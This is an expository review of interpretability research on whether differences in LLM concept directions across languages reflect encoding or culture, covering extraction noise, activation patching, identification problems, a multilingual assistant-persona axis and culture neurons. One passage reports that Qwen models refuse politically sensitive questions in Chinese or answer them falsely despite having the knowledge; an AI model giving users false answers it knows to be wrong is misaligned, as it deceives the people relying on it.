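# Separating culture from language in experiments on multilingual concept representations

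## Concept directions, and why language and culture are hard to tell apart

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. For many abstract concepts, texts that show the concept tend to lie on one side of the space of activations and texts that show its opposite on the other. Texts about fair and unfair treatment, for example, tend to separate this way. A concept direction is a vector that points from one group to the other. Researchers use concept directions to detect a concept in new text. They also add them to a model's activations to push its output toward the concept, which is called steering.

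Most early work of this kind used English. When researchers repeat it in another language, they usually find a somewhat different direction, which could reflect differences in encoding, cultural content, or both. Encoding is the part of the activations that depends on a text's form rather than its meaning. It may differ between Hindi and English because the languages differ in script, grammar, the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in a sentence, and how much of each the model saw in training. Cultural content is what the model represents about a group's norms, practices and meanings, regardless of the language used to ask. For example, a model may have learned that people in India and people in the United States mean different things by fairness. Most experiments use the target country as a proxy for culture, meaning the country that a question is about or whose norms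 an answer should follow.

### Extracting a concept direction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer gives each token of a text a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. Each vector has 1,536 numbers in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often about thirty in models of this size, and each layer adds something to every vector. A layer's activations are the vectors after it has added to them.

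To find a concept direction, one collects texts of both kinds and subtracts the average activation of one kind from that of the other. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, took this recipe beyond English. One of their pairs for the concept of harmfulness consists of a request for a tutorial on making breakfast and a request for a tutorial on making a bomb. They fed both texts to the model, kept the activation at the last token of each, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over all N pairs:

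v = (1/N) · Σ (r⁺ − r⁻)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the activations of the positive and negative texts in a pair, and each layer has its own v. To check that the vector tracks the concept, they took pairs not used in the extraction and computed the dot product of v with each text's activation (the sum of the products of matching entries). The vector passes on a pair if the positive text scores higher. They ran this test for seven concepts, including fairness and truthfulness, in sixteen languages and three model families. They translated English datasets into the other fifteen languages with Google Translate. In a footnote, they left cultural differences in the values themselves to later research.

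The usual measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues computed it between the vectors for the same concept in each pair of languages.

A cosine below 1 does not necessarily mean that two languages differ, because two extractions in a single language also disagree a little. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement in *From Stories to Features*. They had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, with 1,000 stories for each side, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each story. With eight stories per side, two independent extractions of the same direction had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, even though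 either vector sorted unseen stories fairly well. With 128 stories per side, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, and with two separate halves of the full set, it was 0.994 to 0.995.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for this floor. If one splits the texts into two halves and extracts a direction from each, the expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d

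where n is the number of texts on each side before the split, d the number of entries in the vector, and ρ the distance between the two group averages, measured in units of the spread within a group. In an early layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with n = 256 and ρ about 34, κ comes to 196 and the formula predicts 0.980; the measured value was 0.981. So a cosine of 0.98 between English and Hindi, at that sample size and in that layer, would be no sign of a difference at all. The term divergent direction is therefore best kept for a concept direction that differs between two conditions by more than repeated extraction in one condition would produce.

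The stories of Scherbakov and colleagues came in five languages (English, Mandarin Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German), so they give a first indication of the size of the language effect. A direction extracted from four of the languages agreed with one from the fifth at a median cosine of about 0.95. Some of the shortfall is noise, since each language supplied only 200 stories a side. Changing the author had a larger effect than changing the language. Two different models wrote stories in all five languages, and directions from one model's stories agreed with those from the other's at only about 0.87. If a study's Hindi and English items come from different writers, a difference between the results could therefore reflect the writer as well as language or culture.

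Text length can also interfere. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between activations averaged over tokens depends on the number of tokens. The same sentence can take 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens in some languages as in English, so the similarity can change purely because of how the text is encoded.

### A shift of state and a change of direction

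Reports that a model "represents Hindi differently" run together two things that a simple formula keeps apart. Write the activation of a text as

h = m + x·v

where m is the model's average state under the given conditions, x is a number saying how strongly the text shows the concept, and v is the concept direction. (Everything else peculiar to the text averages out over many texts.) A change of language can alter m, or v, or both. The same goes for naming a country in the prompt.

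Suppose that positive texts have x = +1 and negative texts have x = −1. The average activation is then m + v for the positive texts and m − v for the negative texts. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2v, which doesn't depend on the state m. If reading Hindi adds the same vector to every activation, the subtraction removes that vector too, so the concept direction in Hindi is identical to the one in English, with a cosine of 1. The two directions can differ only if v changes.

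Much of what separates languages inside a model is a change in m. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) assumed that a sentence's representation in an early multilingual model was the sum of a part that identifies the language and a part that carries the meaning. They removed the language part by subtracting the average representation of many sentences in that language. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) uses the same idea to steer a model to answer in a given language. Its steering vector is the average activation for that language minus the average over all languages.

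Mathewson (2026) measured this split in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*. He ran words for 101 basic concepts in 135 languages through the encoder of Meta's translation model NLLB-200, and divided the variation among the resulting vectors into a concept part, a constant shift for each language, and a residual for each combination of concept and language. For words without any context, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variation, the language shift for 25.7%, and the residual for 29.6%. Subtracting one concept from another within the same language cancels the language shift, as m cancels above, but not the residuals, so a change in v would have to be in the residuals. The residual share is large, but with one vector for each word it also includes accidents such as an ambiguous translation, and single words in a translation model are quite different from politeness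 in a chatbot.

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from ordinary language models. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to recognise questions with a false premise, such as one asking when Google released ChatGPT. A probe trained on English got 89% right in English and 79% in Khmer, even at the layer where transfer worked best. Shifting the new language's activations so that their average matched the training language's made the probes transfer much better, but did not close the gap entirely. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences in orientation and scale. A more flexible linear map between the languages closed almost all of it.

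A probe's failure in a second language is therefore weak evidence that the concept direction has changed. Most probes compare a score with a fixed cutoff, and a change in m can move all the scores across the cutoff without changing their order. Varshney constructed such a case in work on model compression rather than language. A pure shift lowered accuracy at the old cutoff from 0.735 to 0.550 but did not change how positive examples ranked against negative ones.

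However, m cancels only if both sides of the contrast share the state in question. If the positive texts come from Indian newspapers and the negative ones from American newspapers, v will include the difference between the two presses. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) has a milder version of this problem. It extracted directions for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages by comparing figurative sentences with plain image captions in the same language. The language shift therefore cancelled, but the paper acknowledges that the directions may partly reflect genre and register.

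Their main experiment concerns v. For each language, they averaged the directions from the other languages and removed the component along that average from the language's own direction. The remainder steered worse than the full direction in all 24 combinations of model and language. In English, with the model Qwen3-8B, the remainder produced the intended figure of speech in 8.6% of outputs, compared with 10.2% without steering and 29.8% with the average of the other languages. In Chinese, though, the remainder produced it in 24.2% of outputs, compared with 14.7% without steering and 28.0% with the full Chinese direction. Most of what makes these directions work is therefore common to several languages, but the Chinese direction also seems to contain something effective of its own. The experiment doesn't show whether this comes from the Chinese language or from Chinese culture.

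### Changing the concept without the language

The most direct evidence that models represent concepts separately from languages comes from activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) applied it to word translation in Llama 2 7B. In one prompt, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in another, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. Each prompt began with five worked examples to demonstrate the task.

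They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the same position in the second, one layer at a time. Copying at layers 0 to 11 had no effect, and the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". At layers 12 to 16, the output language changed but the concept did not, and the model answered "limone", Italian for "lemon". At later layers both changed, and the model answered "libro", Italian for "book". The model apparently determines the output language before the concept.

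For the reverse change, they instead copied activations at the last token of the word to be translated, in a given layer and every later layer. When the copying began at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", which expressed the new concept in the original output language.

These results still fit two accounts. In one, the activation is the sum of a concept component and a language component. In the other, the model has a German "book" and a Spanish "book" and a separate route from each to Chinese. To test between these accounts, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over prompts in several languages and patched in the average. If the components add, averaging should preserve the concept and mix only the language components. If concept and language are fused, the model should be unable to use the average. The averaged activation made the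 right answer more probable than a single activation did. Averaging over different prompts within one pair of languages did not, so noise reduction alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. The finding held in other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B.

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) examined when such a shared space forms. The researchers ran the averaging experiment on EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mostly European languages, using 26 versions saved throughout pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They used a larger set of nouns, 398 from a list with human translations, and scored whole words, whereas earlier work had scored only the first token. From early in training onward, the patched translations for most language pairs were about as accurate as ordinary ones, or better, so shared concepts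 did not seem to develop slowly out of separate ones for each language.

How well a language connected to the shared space depended on its share of the training data. Patching helped most when the output was in English, which made up half of the data for the first nine-tenths of training. It helped less in Chinese (3 to 4%) and less still in Russian (2 to 3%). Culture is unlikely to explain this gap, because the nouns tested were words like "skirt" and "mill", but in a table of results by language the gap would look much like a cultural one.

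Körner and colleagues also had native speakers review the outputs, which showed that part of the apparent improvement in translation from averaging came from selecting one sense of an ambiguous word. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model sometimes translated it as "avocado" without the averaged activation, but as "attorney" with it. Its translation of Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Other languages use separate words for the two senses, so the average keeps the sense that most of them share and loses the other.

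Averaging over many languages would obscure a meaning that only one community attaches to a word. The success of the averaged activation therefore shows that the model has a shared core for "book", but gives little evidence about whether it also holds local meanings. The translation task also favors shared concepts, since a word has a correct translation only to the extent that both languages have the concept. Dumas and colleagues note that they studied only simple concepts and none that belongs to a single language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. They suggest that Western bias may spread through the shared space, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Neither group varied the country while keeping the language fixed.

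### The identification problem

Suppose, then, that a concept direction does differ between two languages by more than noise. To attribute the difference, one can write the direction for language l and country c as a sum:

v(l, c) = s + a(l) + b(c) + i(l, c) + e

All conditions share the first term, s. The language part a(l) depends only on the language, and the country part b(c) only on the country. The interaction i(l, c) is specific to a particular pairing of language and country. For instance, a politeness direction might change for Hindi text about India but not for English text about India or Hindi text about the United States. The last term, e, is extraction noise. All five terms are vectors, and the state m is absent because the subtraction has already removed it. The formula sorts differences only by what they vary with, so the language part may include cultural content that a language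 carries wherever people speak it.

Now take the usual experiment, in which English stands for the United States and Hindi for India. Give the directions three entries so that the arithmetic is easy to follow, and ignore noise:

English/US = (10, 0, 0)
Hindi/India = (10, 4, 3)

The dot product is 10·10 + 0·4 + 0·3 = 100. The first vector has length 10 and the second has length √(100 + 16 + 9) = √125, about 11.18. The cosine is 100/111.8, or about 0.894. If each vector were computed from enough texts, this would count as a divergent direction, and the divergence is the difference between the two vectors, (0, 4, 3).

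With English/US as the baseline, we still need to say how much of (0, 4, 3) comes from Hindi and how much from India. Here are three answers that set the interaction to zero for now.

| Reading | Part due to Hindi | Part due to India | Predicted Hindi/India direction | Cosine with English/US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All language | (0, 4, 3) | (0, 0, 0) | (10, 4, 3) | 0.894 |
| All culture | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 4, 3) | (10, 4, 3) | 0.894 |
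| Some of each | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 3) | (10, 4, 3) | 0.894 |

All three reproduce the data exactly. So do countless others, including some in which the two parts partly cancel. For example, a Hindi part of (0, 9, 3) and an India part of (0, −5, 0) add up to the same vector. Setting both parts to zero and assigning everything to the interaction also fits. Statisticians would call a(l) and b(c) unidentified, because different values of them predict the same observations. The experiment supplies two vectors, but the model has four unknown ones: the shared part, the language difference, the country difference and the interaction.

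Adding languages does not separate the effects of language and country if each language is paired with only one country. Sixteen such pairs yield sixteen vectors, but there are 31 components to estimate even without interactions: one shared part, fifteen language differences and fifteen country differences. Studies that translate one English dataset into many languages, as Xu and colleagues did, have the same problem. Translation keeps the wording of the items parallel but leaves the country unstated, so a model may infer India from Hindi text.

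A combination that breaks the pairing, such as English text with India as the target country, can separate the parts. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Language over Content*, used countries that share a language to do this, and *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varied the prompt language and an explicit statement of the user's country separately. A crossed design goes further and includes every combination of prompt language and target country. Without at least one combination that breaks the pairing, adding more Hindi and English texts gives a more precise estimate of the vector (0, 4, 3) but no information about how to divide it.

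## The view that language explains the divergence

The simplest way to divide the vector (0, 4, 3) is to attribute all of it to the Hindi language. On this view, a model has one concept of fairness, and the direction for it changes between languages because of differences in encoding and the translation systems that most test items have passed through, not because of what people in India think is fair.

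### Divergence and the training data

Xu and colleagues provided the early evidence. They compared their directions for seven value concepts across languages and found that agreement depended on each language's share of the model's pretraining data, in a pattern that changed from one model to another. About 90% of Llama 2's pretraining text is English, and no other language in the study reaches 0.2%. In the 7B chat version, the English directions agreed somewhat less with those of the other languages than those did with one another. BLOOMZ's training data is more evenly mixed, with 30% English, 16% Chinese and 13% French. In its 7B version, the English directions agreed with those of most other languages that had at least 1% of the data. The directions for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, which have half a percent or less, agreed poorly with the rest. So did those for Spanish, which has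 11%, and Xu and colleagues had no explanation for this.

Culture alone does not easily explain this difference between the models. Both models received the same translated sentences, and the culture of English speakers does not depend on the model. If that culture made the English directions unusual, English should have been an outlier in both models.

However, English was only partly isolated in Llama 2. English and French vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.95. English vectors for different concepts, such as fairness and toxicity, had an average cosine of 0.56, so a cosine near 0.5 in these data indicates no special relationship.

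Related languages also tended to agree. Tamil and Telugu, both Dravidian languages, had similar directions in BLOOMZ, although neither agreed well with English. When Xu and colleagues pooled all language pairs in Llama 2 7B, the agreement between two languages had almost no correlation with how closely related they were (−0.04). When they grouped the pairs by the languages' share of the training data, the correlation with relatedness rose to 0.77, compared with 0.63 for similarity of syntax and 0.21 for geographic closeness. This order is what we would expect if language explained the divergence, but it is not decisive evidence, because related languages often belong to communities with a shared history.

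Llama 2 and BLOOMZ differ in much more than the proportions of their training data, so a causal test requires training models for the purpose. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models with the same architecture, tokenizer and data source. Some were trained only on English, and others on English and one of eight other languages. The researchers measured where 1,000 English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as where "wedding dress" fell between red and white. Separate training runs give a model different internal coordinates, so the researchers first used 3,000 other English words to rotate each pair of models into alignment.

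In all 32 comparisons, adding a second language moved the English concepts further than changing the random seed did. The median disagreement beyond seed variation was 0.16 when both models were trained on the same amount of English, and 0.53 when the English-only model was trained on twice as much. When the models had no English documents in common, the figures were 0.18 and 0.32, respectively. Both the amount of English and the second language itself therefore seem to matter.

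The second of these effects can't be attributed wholly to language. Mukherjee and colleagues list differences in word meaning, differences in which words occur together, and competition for the model's parameters as possible mechanisms. Competition for parameters would be an effect of encoding. But if a model placed wedding dresses nearer to red because it was trained on text about Chinese weddings, the cultural content it had acquired would be affecting its English.

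*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) gives little support to the idea that rarer languages diverge because the model has seen too few translations linking them to English. The paper compares four models of 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, with translated sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. The proportion had little or no effect on how well the languages aligned, and even the model without added translations developed a partly shared space.

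The amount of training data also does not fully explain sharing between languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested how well a model's syntactic mechanisms transfer from one language to another. The researchers expected languages with more training data to transfer best to others, but found only a weak relationship for two of the three constructions they studied. The languages that gave and received the most transfer tended to have the most typical grammar. This result does not count against the language view, because grammar is also part of encoding. It is still unknown whether concepts such as fairness follow the same pattern as syntax.

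### What translated items leave out

Xu and colleagues took their fairness items from StereoSet, an English dataset of stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession. In one pair, a mother at home is either doing yardwork outside (the positive text) or cooking in the kitchen (the negative text). A Tamil translation of this pair still concerns the same stereotype. A Tamil writer asked for examples of unfair treatment might have chosen caste, which is not among the dataset's four categories.

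A concept direction is an average over the items, so it can reflect only the instances of the concept that the items contain. Translated items therefore cannot reveal instances that only one culture recognizes. High agreement between English and Tamil on such items shows that the model treats the English examples similarly in both languages, but its wider concept of fairness may still differ between them.

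Translation does not remove culture completely, though. The Tamil sentence about the mother may call up associations with mothers and kitchens that the English sentence does not. Language does affect models' answers in this way. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which prompting Western-made models in other languages moved their answers toward other cultures. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) also reports that a model's estimates of social norms varied more between societies when the prompts were in the local languages. A direction extracted from translated items could thus differ between languages for cultural reasons even though each item keeps its literal meaning.

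Bad translations could also produce some of the same pattern as weak representations, because translation systems usually do worse in languages with little training data. Xu and colleagues argue that errors affecting all languages alike would leave the overall pattern intact, but errors are unlikely to be that uniform. They add that translated text tends to resemble its English source, which should have made the directions more similar, yet English still stood apart in Llama 2.

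### The assistant persona in 31 languages

The largest body of evidence for the language view concerns the assistant persona, a concept with no obvious link to any one country. Chat models answer as a helpful assistant by default but can be told to play other characters. The Assistant Axis is the direction in activation space that separates the default character from the others. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted this axis separately in English and 30 other languages, mainly from the model Qwen3-32B.

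Yoo and colleagues used 30 roles, including an alien, a doctor and a hacker, and 50 questions, such as what advice the model would give for maintaining friendships. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol translated the role instructions and the questions. Qwen answered the questions once without a role and again in each role, and another model judged whether each answer was fully in character. Yoo and colleagues discarded the role answers that were not, averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, and subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant.

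The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. It had a correlation of 0.774 with a language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. The table divides the 30 languages by that share. The fourth column uses an alternative method that replaces the 30 roles with five that lie far from the assistant.

| Share of Common Crawl | Languages | Mean cosine with English | Mean cosine, alternative method | Answers fully in role |
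|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 68% |
| Below 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 0.713 | 38% |

The last column suggests that the trend may be an artifact. If the model stays in character less often in Swahili, the Swahili axis is computed from fewer answers. Yoo and colleagues recomputed every axis from all the answers, in character or not, and the correlation was still 0.774. The trend also appeared in two other models, more strongly in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) than in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482).

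Tokenization accounts for part of the trend. Languages that need more tokens per character had lower cosines with English, and this correlation (−0.875) was stronger than the one with Common Crawl share. When Yoo and colleagues put both predictors in one regression, both remained significant, with coefficients of 0.485 for the share and −0.429 for tokens per character. In a similar regression that included the share, the distance between a language's basic vocabulary and that of English was not significant. Either tokenization or the amount of data as the cause is consistent with the language view, because both concern encoding.

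The axes still had much in common. When Yoo and colleagues estimated which words each axis makes the model more likely to produce, the top word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages. But the differences between the axes had some practical effect, since steering with a language's own axis changed the model's behavior slightly more than steering with the English one.

It is less clear whether other concepts diverge as much. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for positive and negative sentiment from word lists in 11 languages and used them to steer three models. For most of the languages with less training data, the direction from all the lists combined worked better than the one from the English list alone. Part of this advantage may come from the inclusion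 of each language's own words in the combined list. Laurent and colleagues also attribute part of it to vector length, because the long English vectors overwhelmed the smaller activations of languages with little data. An English vector can therefore work badly in another language for reasons other than its direction, so sentiment directions may diverge less than the assistant persona does. The extraction method also matters, as the two columns of cosines in the table show.

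The study is also limited as evidence for the language view because Yoo and colleagues had the model write its own answers, whereas Xu and colleagues had models read fixed translations. Some of the questions concern hospitality to strangers, social status and responsibility for the actions of one's ancestors. If Qwen gives different advice on these matters in Hindi than in English, the activations will reflect that difference as well as the change of language. Subtraction removes what the default answers and the role answers share, but a Hindi-speaking assistant and a Hindi-speaking doctor may not differ in the same way as their English-speaking counterparts.

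### Correcting for extraction noise

Two independent extractions of the English axis had a cosine of 0.969, while two extractions of the Swahili axis had a cosine of only 0.886. Some of the distance between Swahili and English is therefore noise, and these two figures are enough to estimate how much.

Let a be the true English direction and b the true Swahili direction, meaning those that an unlimited number of answers would give. The extracted directions are

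u = a + e and w = b + f

where e and f are errors that would come out differently in another run. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent random errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to a and b. Their dot products are therefore close to zero, which leaves u·w ≈ a·b. But the errors make the vectors longer, since |u|² ≈ |a|² + |e|². Noise thus lowers the cosine by increasing the lengths in its denominator.

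A second English extraction, u′ = a + e′, shows by how much. The dot product u·u′ is about |a|². If both runs are equally noisy, u and u′ have the same length, and their cosine is

r₁ = |a|² / |u|²

So |a| = |u|·√r₁, and in the same way |b| = |w|·√r₂ for Swahili. Substituting these lengths gives the cosine between the true directions:

cos(a, b) ≈ cos(u, w) / √(r₁ · r₂)

For Swahili, this is 0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.378 / 0.927, or about 0.41. Psychologists apply the same correction to correlations between tests that are not perfectly reliable.

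If the English and Swahili directions were identical, the observed cosine would be about 0.93, the value of the denominator. Noise alone could lower it to the observed 0.378 only if two Swahili extractions agreed at about 0.15. The Swahili direction therefore clearly diverges from the English one.

The correction removes only errors that change from one run to the next. If both Swahili runs used the same faulty translation of a role, the error would appear in both axes, and the formula would count it as part of the true direction. No native speakers checked the translations, so the corrected value of 0.41 may still reflect translation errors. Errors common to the English and Swahili runs would instead make the two directions look more alike than they are.

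### Resource level and region

A correlation with Common Crawl share does not show that the amount of text causes the divergence. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) makes this point about a similar correlation in reading comprehension. Languages with fewer resources may also differ in tokenization, in the quality and variety of their texts, and in which parts of the world those texts cover, which is close to a difference in cultural content.

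In the assistant study, language and culture are clearly confounded. The nine languages with the smallest shares are Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili, all from Asia or Africa. Seven of the eleven with the largest shares are European. Someone who thought cultural distance from the English-speaking world drives the divergence would have predicted much the same ranking.

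The averages allow a rough check on whether cultural distance explains the gap. The eleven languages with the largest shares of data have a mean cosine of 0.846 with English. Seven are European, and the other four are Japanese, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese, whose cosine is 0.621. Even if all seven European languages were as close to English as Spanish, the closest of all, Japanese, Vietnamese and Indonesian would need to average about 0.77 to produce that mean, far above the 0.577 of the languages with the smallest shares. Unless Japan, Vietnam and Indonesia are culturally much closer to the English-speaking world than India is, the amount of data explains the gap well and cultural distance does not.

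### The Chinese exception

Chinese does not fit the data explanation. It has one of the largest shares of Common Crawl in the study, but its axis is further from the English axis than that of any other language with a share above 1%. Its mean cosine with the remaining languages is also low, at 0.509, compared with 0.785 among those languages. Noise is not a plausible cause. Yoo and colleagues do not report repeat agreement for Chinese, but even if its extraction were as noisy as the Swahili extraction, the corrected cosine with English would be only 0.67.

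Common Crawl probably understates the amount of Chinese in Qwen's training data, because a Chinese company developed the model. Given the general trend, more data should have brought Chinese closer to English. English must also have a large share in Qwen, yet the English axis agrees with most of the others. This counts against one possible defense of the language view, that a language with a very large share develops directions of its own, as English seemed to do in Llama 2.

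Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant has a component that the English one lacks. Qwen models refuse to answer politically sensitive questions in Chinese, or answer them falsely, even when they have the relevant knowledge. Training a model to follow such rules could change its whole persona. Two findings support this. The Chinese axis is longer than any other, so the default assistant is unusually far from the roles, and "adherence" is one of the words associated with the assistant end of the axis. If they are right, the cause is a developer's policy for one language, not the encoding of Chinese or the shared norms of Chinese speakers. A study that used the Chinese language as a proxy for China would probably report the result as a cultural difference.

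The other end of the axis, role-playing, is associated with Chinese literary words in most languages, such as the word for "eternal", but with casual English words in Chinese, such as "really", "funny" and "guys". Role-playing may therefore differ from the default partly by drifting toward the vocabulary of another language, and that drift would have to take a different form when the text is already Chinese.

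The explanation could also be cultural, since Chinese texts may portray assistants, or fictional characters, differently than texts in other languages do. Testing models from developers outside China could help distinguish this from a policy specific to Qwen, because only a difference in portrayal should make Chinese an outlier in those models too.

### A prediction about socio-cultural words

The two views also differ on which concepts should vary most between languages. If culture drives the divergence, words for social life should vary more than words for rivers, trees and walking, because people everywhere encounter much the same physical world. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) found the reverse in 81 languages.

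The researchers used 196 basic words and two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R-large. They compared the relations among words instead of extracting directions. Within each language, they measured the distance between the vectors for each pair of words and ranked the pairs from closest to furthest. They then compared the rankings for every pair of languages. A score of 0 means the two rankings are identical, and 1 means they are unrelated. The method doesn't require aligning the languages, and shifting all the word vectors in one language by a constant doesn't change the score.

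In mBERT, the average score was 0.874 for words that Wang and colleagues classed as socio-cultural and 0.924 for words about nature and motion. In XLM-R-large, the scores were 0.922 and 0.977. Lower scores mean more similar rankings, so both models organized the socio-cultural words more similarly across languages. The difference is modest, however, and because all four scores are close to 1, the rankings had little in common in either group.

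The test of this prediction is also weaker than the name "socio-cultural" suggests, because the group's 59 words include numerals, colors, sizes, times of day, and actions such as "cut" and "hit". Words for relatives, such as "mother" and "husband", are in a biological group. "Good", "bad" and "correct" are on the list, but fairness and politeness are not. Numerals have a fixed order in every language, which alone would make their relations similar across languages. When Wang and colleagues used another classification, which moved 22 words, including those for one to four, into different groups, the gap shrank from 0.050 to 0.037 in mBERT and from 0.055 to 0.035 in XLM-R-large.

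One of their results gives some support to the cultural view. When they estimated the effects of geographic distance and language relatedness together, the socio-cultural words differed more between languages that were farther apart. No other group of words showed this in both models. Contact between neighboring communities or shared customs could produce this pattern. But the association with relatedness was about twice as strong and appeared in all four groups of words.

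These models can reveal differences in how words are used across languages, but they are poor evidence about concept directions in current chatbots. They were trained to fill in missing words and had no training as assistants. Wang and colleagues also gave them each word without a sentence to show which sense was meant. Encoding could fail badly under these conditions. More than half of the usable Javanese vectors in mBERT were duplicates, and the researchers had to drop the language. The design also assigns each language a single location, so it treats Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima as if they lived in the same place.

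## The view that culture has a representation of its own

One can also attribute the whole of (0, 4, 3) to India. On this view, a model stores what it has learned about Indian norms and practices in separate components and uses them whether the text is in Hindi or English. Switching these components off (ablation) should then damage the model's answers about India in every language but leave its Hindi intact, and adding them to the activations should make an English answer more Indian. Namazifard and Galke (2025) ablated individual neurons in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) added steering vectors to the activations in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*.

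### Subtracting language neurons from culture neurons

In this work, a neuron is a unit inside a layer that computes one number for each token. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons in 32 layers. Namazifard and Galke counted a neuron as active on a token when its number was above zero. They first looked for neurons that respond to a particular language by running 100 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of six languages (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian) through the model and recording the share of tokens on which each neuron was active.

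Write p(k) for a neuron's share in language k. Dividing it by the sum over all six languages gives q(k) = p(k) / Σ p(j), and the neuron's entropy is

H = −Σ q(k) · ln q(k)

Entropy ranges from 0, for a neuron that is active in only one language, to ln 6 (about 1.79), for a neuron that is equally active in all six. A neuron that is active on 30% of Persian tokens and 2% of the tokens in each of the other languages has a q of 0.75 for Persian and 0.05 for each of the others, which gives an entropy H of about 0.96. Namazifard and Galke took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language neurons, provided that each was active often enough in at least one language.

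For culture neurons, they computed the same score on MUREL, a collection of texts they assembled from 69 public datasets. It contains about 14 million tokens for each of six cultures, of which they used 10 million. The texts include proverbs, idioms, poems, fairy tales, questions about local knowledge, and examples of requests and apologies. They also include answers to value surveys, rewritten as statements such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life).

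A neuron that appears on both the Persian language list and the Persian culture list may respond only to the language. Namazifard and Galke therefore removed the language neurons L from the culture neurons C for each culture, and called the remainder, C \ L, pure culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained in the four models they studied (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B).

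To find out what these neurons do, the researchers set them to zero and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, on 100,000 new MUREL tokens per culture. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off a culture's neurons greatly raised perplexity on that culture's own texts, and switching off only the pure ones caused about 76.3% of that rise. Perplexity rose little on the other five cultures' texts. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

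Namazifard and Galke concluded that models hold much of their cultural knowledge in neurons that are largely independent of language processing. The preprint's abstract describes culture neurons as adjustable "independently" of language neurons, while the version published under the same title (Namazifard and Galke Poech, 2025) has "largely independently".

### What can survive the subtraction

The main weakness of this argument, which Namazifard and Galke do not discuss, is that MUREL pairs culture with language, as the English/US and Hindi/India experiment does. It represents Iranian culture with Persian texts and Danish culture with Danish texts, so no score computed on MUREL alone can separate the Persian language from Iranian culture. The conclusion therefore depends on the Wikipedia list containing every neuron that responds to language.

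The 1% cutoff makes this unlikely. It selects about 4,588 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B no matter how many respond to a particular language. Suppose a neuron for Danish word endings ranks 4,700th on Wikipedia and 4,400th on MUREL. It narrowly misses the language list but makes the culture list, so it is classified as a pure culture neuron.

Differences between encyclopedia articles and the texts in MUREL could have a larger effect. Wikipedia articles seldom address the reader, so a neuron for the Persian verb endings that go with "you" might activate too rarely there to count as a language neuron. MUREL's requests and apologies would activate it much more often. The subtraction would then classify a piece of Persian grammar as Iranian culture.

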